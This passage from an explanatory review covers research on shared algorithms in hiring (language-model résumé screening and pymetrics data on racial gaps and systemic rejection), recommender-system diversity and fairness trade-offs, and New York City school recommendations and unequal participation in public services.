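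The prediction about firms held only in part. Of the four markets that used language models, the one with a single shared model produced the worst hires, as expected. But the one that used the latest models produced the best, even though their errors overlap more than those of randomly chosen models. Some models in the full set rate résumés poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.30, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for the five latest models. This result doesn't contradict Peng and Garg's theory, which compares equally accurate evaluators, but it suggests that a firm gains more from replacing a weak model than from choosing one that its rivals don't use. The comparison relies on hand ratings of just 30 résumés for 15 jobs.

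In a later simulation, *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) also tested for bias. They had ten open models from 2025 or later choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Part of the rise came from the models getting better at picking the applicant whose skills and experience suited the job. But post-training also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. After post-training, the share rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by age, race and gender, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of this inequality to age.

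### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records that show what happens when employers actually use a common vendor, which simulations can't. The records come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. They cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The games measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. These models are much simpler than language models. On average, they recommended 58% of the applicants for a position.

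American guidelines flag possible discrimination when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as the guidelines do for a single employer. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5% failed it for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Most applicants did not report their race, so the true numbers could be higher.

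The other main finding is systemic exclusion, in which an applicant is rejected for every position they apply to. Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended against 10% for all four. Among those who applied to ten, it recommended against 4% for all ten. If each position independently rejected the average 42% of its applicants, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figure was higher at every number of applications. They estimate that an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Few people apply that often, however. About 84% of applicants applied through pymetrics only once, and just 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people.

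Some overlap in employers' decisions is unsurprising, because pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other employers. Unrelated employers would also agree about many applicants if some are better qualified. The researchers have no measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. For ten applications, the expected rate was 6.4% and the observed rate was 3.2%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore come from having a single vendor. The comparison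 is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would lead independent employers to reject the same people.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers wrote that the tools "increase racial bias", a claim that would require a comparison with hiring without them. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, was more careful in a *Q&A* with Smith (2026), where she said, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

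The data show whom pymetrics recommended, but not who got an interview or an offer. A recommendation only puts an application in the pool that a recruiter may read, and someone pymetrics rejected four times may have found work through an employer that doesn't use it. Equal recommendation rates would have given Black and Asian applicants about 41,000 more recommendations at the flagged positions, but if the number of jobs is fixed, these would mostly have changed who got hired rather than how many people did.

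### What leaderboards and audits could measure

To find out whether screening software rejects capable people, Bana suggests that employers let a random selection of applicants past the algorithm and see how they do. This would supply the measure of ability that her study lacks. She and her co-authors also want agencies to monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor, and legislators to consider requiring vendors to share data with researchers.

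Kim and colleagues propose that leaderboards track how closely models' errors are correlated. This would need no new tests, since leaderboards already test many models on the same questions, and it would help developers choose models that work well together. Jo and colleagues' results suggest that these figures would be useful only if a leaderboard included a varied set of models and explained how it accounts for difficult questions.

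New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that few analyses examine correlations between models or several firms' use of the same model. The city's guidance appears to let a vendor's auditor merge data from many employers, the same kind of pooling that hid the racial gaps in individual pymetrics positions. Merged selection rates also can't reveal systemic exclusion, because an auditor would have to follow individual applicants from one employer to the next to detect it.

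## Recommender systems and public services, in models and in use

A recommender system ranks items for a person. Garg and his co-authors have modelled the common complaints that these systems make suggestions that are too alike and that many items never reach anyone. They have also built a feed of research posts and, with New York City's schools, a system that recommends high schools.

### Variety when people use only a few items

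In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the conflict designers often see between accuracy and variety comes from how they measure accuracy. A standard measure counts how many items on a list the user would like, but someone choosing a film for the evening needs only one good option.

Suppose a user wants genre A with probability 0.7 and genre B with probability 0.3. Each film of the right genre satisfies the user half the time, and a film of the wrong genre never does. The system can show four films.

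| List | Expected number of satisfying films | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Four A | 1.4 | 0.656 |
| Three A, one B | 1.2 | 0.7625 |
| Two A, two B | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The standard measure favours four A films. But the fourth A film helps only if the user wants A and dislikes the other three, so it adds just 0.044 to the chance of success. A B film in its place adds 0.15. With a films from A and b from B, the chance of at least one success is

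$$1-0.7\times0.5^{a}-0.3\times0.5^{b}$$

The best mix for a list of 20 is 11 A films and 9 B films. A films never outnumber B films by more than two, however long the list is, so the split approaches half and half even though the user wants A more than twice as often.

The best mix changes if some films are much better than others. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, had proposed that recommendations should match a user's habits, which here means 70% A. Peng and colleagues show that this is the best mix for a long list when film values follow an exponential distribution. If a few films are far better than the rest, one more A film still has a real chance of being outstanding, so the best list has a larger share of A films. Extreme values matter here, as in Peng and Garg's hiring model, because both models depend on the best of several draws.

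In the model, the best selection can also include more items from the less popular category. Suppose each milk satisfies three-quarters of the shoppers who want milk, and each ice cream satisfies half of those who want ice cream. A shop with plenty of shelf space should then stock about twice as many ice creams as milks, however many more people want milk.

These results apply to an idealised user who wants exactly one category and uses only a few items. If the user consumed the whole list, as with a playlist, the film example would again favour A alone. Peng and colleagues warn against reading this as a case for sameness, because they leave out other reasons for variety, such as the possibility that people enjoy it.

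### Fairness to items and its cost to users

A system that shows people only their likely favourites can leave many items unseen, which matters when the items are job seekers or new songs. Sophie Greenwood, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, studied this problem with Garg and a colleague, using preprints (papers posted online before peer review). In their simulated recommender, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers.

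A rule that guarantees every item some exposure means that some users see things they like less. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) ask how much the worst-off user loses as a result. They compare what each user gets with what their favourite item would give them, and what each item gets with what it would get if everyone saw it.

How much users lose under a rule that treats items equally depends on how much their tastes differ. If half the users love one item and half love another, everyone can have their favourite and both items do well. If everyone loves the first item and finds the second nearly worthless, treating the items equally means showing each half the time, and users lose about half the value they could have had. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for two groups with opposite tastes, the loss is smallest when the groups are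 equal in size and grows as one group becomes a larger share of users. They conclude that a platform should apply such a rule to all its users together instead of separately to groups with similar tastes.

New users may lose more than others under the rule. Suppose one group values three papers at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the other group values them in the reverse order. Nobody much wants the middle paper, but the rule requires the system to show it to someone. The system knows nothing about a newcomer, so it assumes average tastes: 0.505, 0.1 and 0.505. On that guess, the middle paper gives the newcomer about 20% of the value of a favourite, against 10% for a known user. The newcomer therefore seems to lose least by being shown it, but actually belongs to one of the two groups and also gets only 10%. In the worst case that Greenwood and colleagues construct, the rule makes the loss from misjudging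 newcomers almost total, even though the system is trying to protect its worst-off user. Without the rule, the loss is at most half.

This worst case did not appear on average in their test. They estimated computer scientists' interest in 14,307 papers from 2020 by comparing the text with each scientist's own earlier papers. They drew samples of 500 scientists and 200 papers, and hid the histories of 10% of the scientists. Guaranteeing papers up to about 90% of the best achievable exposure made the simulated recommendations only slightly worse for readers, though the loss was larger among scientists with similar interests. Recommendations for the scientists with hidden histories were already so poor that the guarantee did not increase the loss from misjudging their interests. But text similarity is a rough measure of interest that only weakly predicted which papers the scientists later cited,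 and nobody in the test received a recommendation.

### A research feed with real users

Garg's Paper Skygest is a feed in use on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders build feeds for its members. According to *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026), the feed collects posts that link to a journal or preprint site, or that contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. From these, it shows each user the posts from accounts they follow, newest first. It does not predict what a user will like, so it does not test either model.

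The feed opened in March 2025 and drew an average of 1,029 users a day over the next six months. Greenwood and Garg counted about 1.5 million visits in that period, or 1.07 million after they removed accounts with implausibly heavy use. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Bluesky sometimes loads the feed before anyone looks at it. About half the users who got past the opening consent notices largely stopped using the feed after a week, but an average of 810 people a week used it on at least five days.

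Greenwood and Garg tested whether the feed changed behaviour by comparing 796 users' likes in the week before and the week after they first opened it. Users liked an average of 0.56 more posts about papers in the week after, and the share of their likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points. Comparing shares helps to rule out a general increase in activity as the cause, but people may have tried the feed because they were already becoming more interested in research.

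Users were also four times as likely to like a post that appeared first in their feed as one that never appeared higher than fifth. This fits the assumption that people use only the top few items, but some users may have opened the feed just after a friend posted in order to see that post. A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Since November 2025, a random subset of users has received a version of the feed that includes reposts and quoted posts, but Greenwood and Garg report no results from it.

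### School recommendations that defeat themselves

Schools have a fixed number of places, unlike a post that any number of people can read. In New York, eighth-graders rank their choices from more than 900 high-school programmes, and a central algorithm assigns places. In research with Kenny Peng, Emily Ryu, Jon Kleinberg and Eva Tardos, Garg found that Black, Hispanic and low-income students disproportionately undermatch. A student undermatches when they could have got into a higher-rated programme, no farther from home than the one they ended up at, if they had applied.

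Telling each student about the better programme can fail as a remedy if many students follow the advice. For example, a programme with 100 places might normally attract 90 applicants, so that everyone who applies gets in. If the city recommends it to 500 more students and a fifth of them apply, 190 people compete for 100 places. Ninety are rejected, possibly including some whom the city had told they were almost certain to get in.

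Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, worked with the city's school system to design a way to avoid this. They used the previous year's applications to simulate how students would respond, and capped the number of recommendations for each programme so that likely applicants would still get in. They then gave as many students as possible one recommendation before giving anyone a second. The table compares three methods in simulations where a fifth of students follow the advice.

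| Method | Recommendations | Students advised | Acceptance rate at recommended programmes | Students placed in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend every suitable programme | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Cap the recommendations | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Cap them and spread them out | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last method placed more students while making far fewer recommendations. It also helped students with only one suitable programme nearby, whose acceptance rate was 51.6% when the system recommended everything and 76.2% when it capped and spread the recommendations.

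These simulations assume that students who follow the advice put the recommended programme first. In the randomised trial that followed, fewer than a quarter of the students who listed a recommended programme put it first. For the trial, which ran during the 2025–26 admissions round, the city emailed recommendations to the families of 444 students from middle schools that send few students to high-performing high schools, and 822 similar students formed the control group. In the emailed group, 16.4% listed a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the control group listed one that the system would have recommended to them.

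The evidence on where students were placed is weaker. In the emailed group, 5.6% were placed in such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group. This difference of about ten students isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.071). Chiang and colleagues also caution that a place in a recommended programme doesn't necessarily make a student better off.

No recommended programme rejected an emailed student, but the trial was too small to show that the caps work. Only 25 emailed students were considered for a recommended programme, because the others who listed one got a place they had ranked higher. In the control group, only one of 28 was rejected. The researchers deliberately kept the trial small and used 15 programmes, none of them in the Bronx or Staten Island.

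However, caps don't add places, and Chiang and colleagues estimate that even if every student followed the advice, those 15 programmes could take only 873 of the 4,982 eligible students without turning away too many applicants who had been likely to get in. That is still far more than the 42 who got such places in 2024–25, but some of the additional students would displace applicants with lower chances of admission. The caps also go out of date. When the researchers recalculated them with the following year's applications, the caps for four of the 15 programmes fell to zero.

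### Who takes part

The school match relies on families to find good programmes and rank them. In *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews*, Garg (2025) argues that such public systems favour people with time and knowledge. He calls this heterogeneous participation, meaning that some groups use a system more, or more effectively, than others with the same needs. He asks whether the information these systems collect justifies skewing who gets scarce public resources.

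Some of his evidence comes from 311, the phone and online service through which New Yorkers report problems such as potholes and fallen trees. Few reports from a neighbourhood could mean that it has few problems or that people there seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate these explanations by using duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and later ones show how quickly people report a problem once it is there:

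$$\text{reporting rate}=\frac{\text{further reports}}{\text{days observed after the first report}},\qquad \text{average delay}=\frac{1}{\text{reporting rate}}$$

Suppose ten fallen branches each lie in the street for 20 days after the first report, a total of 200 days. If residents make 40 further reports in that time, the rate is 0.2 reports a day per branch, and a new branch would wait five days on average for its first report. If they make ten, the average wait would be 20 days.

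Using reports about street trees, Liu and colleagues found that people reported problems about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, after adjusting for the type of problem. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer and whiter, and in those with more college graduates. The method assumes that people report at a steady rate. If neighbours stop calling once they think someone else has, the method will overestimate the reporting delay, and it could exaggerate the gap between neighbourhoods if this happens more in some than in others. The researchers checked their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when the storm damage occurred.

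Garg also found that, after adjusting for population, requests for new trees in 2015–2024 rose with a neighbourhood's median income and fell with its vulnerability to heat, so the places that most needed shade tended to ask for fewer trees. The city has stopped taking such requests and now plants on a schedule that puts the most heat-vulnerable neighbourhoods first.

Garg reports that in the school match, the gap between the programmes students got and those they could have got was almost twice as large for the most competitive Black and Hispanic students as for their Asian and white peers. This held for several measures of quality, including graduation rates and college enrolment. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of research on school choice, describes evidence from New York that inaccurate beliefs about quality and not knowing that certain schools exist both contribute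 to the gap. But a lack of information does not explain the whole gap, as Garg says some families also prefer schools with more students of their own race.

### Using people's input without relying on it

Garg proposes a "best of both worlds" approach, in which governments still ask people what they need and use their answers, but guarantee "sufficient" service to those who don't take part. The city could, for example, decide how many trees each neighbourhood gets according to need, and let residents' requests influence exactly where they are planted.

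He and his colleagues designed something similar for the New York Public Library, which lets people order books from any branch. Residents of richer neighbourhoods used this service more, and it drew books away from branches in poorer ones. Their design changes which branches send the books, so that the library can fill every order without disproportionately emptying the shelves of branches in poorer neighbourhoods.

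Garg concedes that advice helps only those who use it. In the school trial, which came after his essay, only about a fifth of the emailed families clicked a link to a recommended school. A default placement could guarantee a good place even to families who ignore recommendations, but someone else would have to give up that place. Garg accepts that defaults may leave active users worse off when resources are scarce. If people gain less from taking part, some may also stop, and the city would lose useful information.

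The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't define "sufficient". Garg calls the standard subjective and leaves it to policymakers and the public, asking only that they choose it openly. But what his proposal requires depends almost entirely on that choice. New York already places students whom the match leaves unassigned, so a low enough standard would require no change. A high standard could require taking places at sought-after schools from students who had ranked those schools.

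Garg also suggests that asking people for their preferences may be worthwhile only where they differ more in what they want than in their ability to take part. By that test, the case for choice is stronger for schools than for street trees. Among families surveyed after the school trial, the most common reason for not adding a recommended programme was that its academic focus didn't suit the child, which an official assigning places by default wouldn't know without asking.
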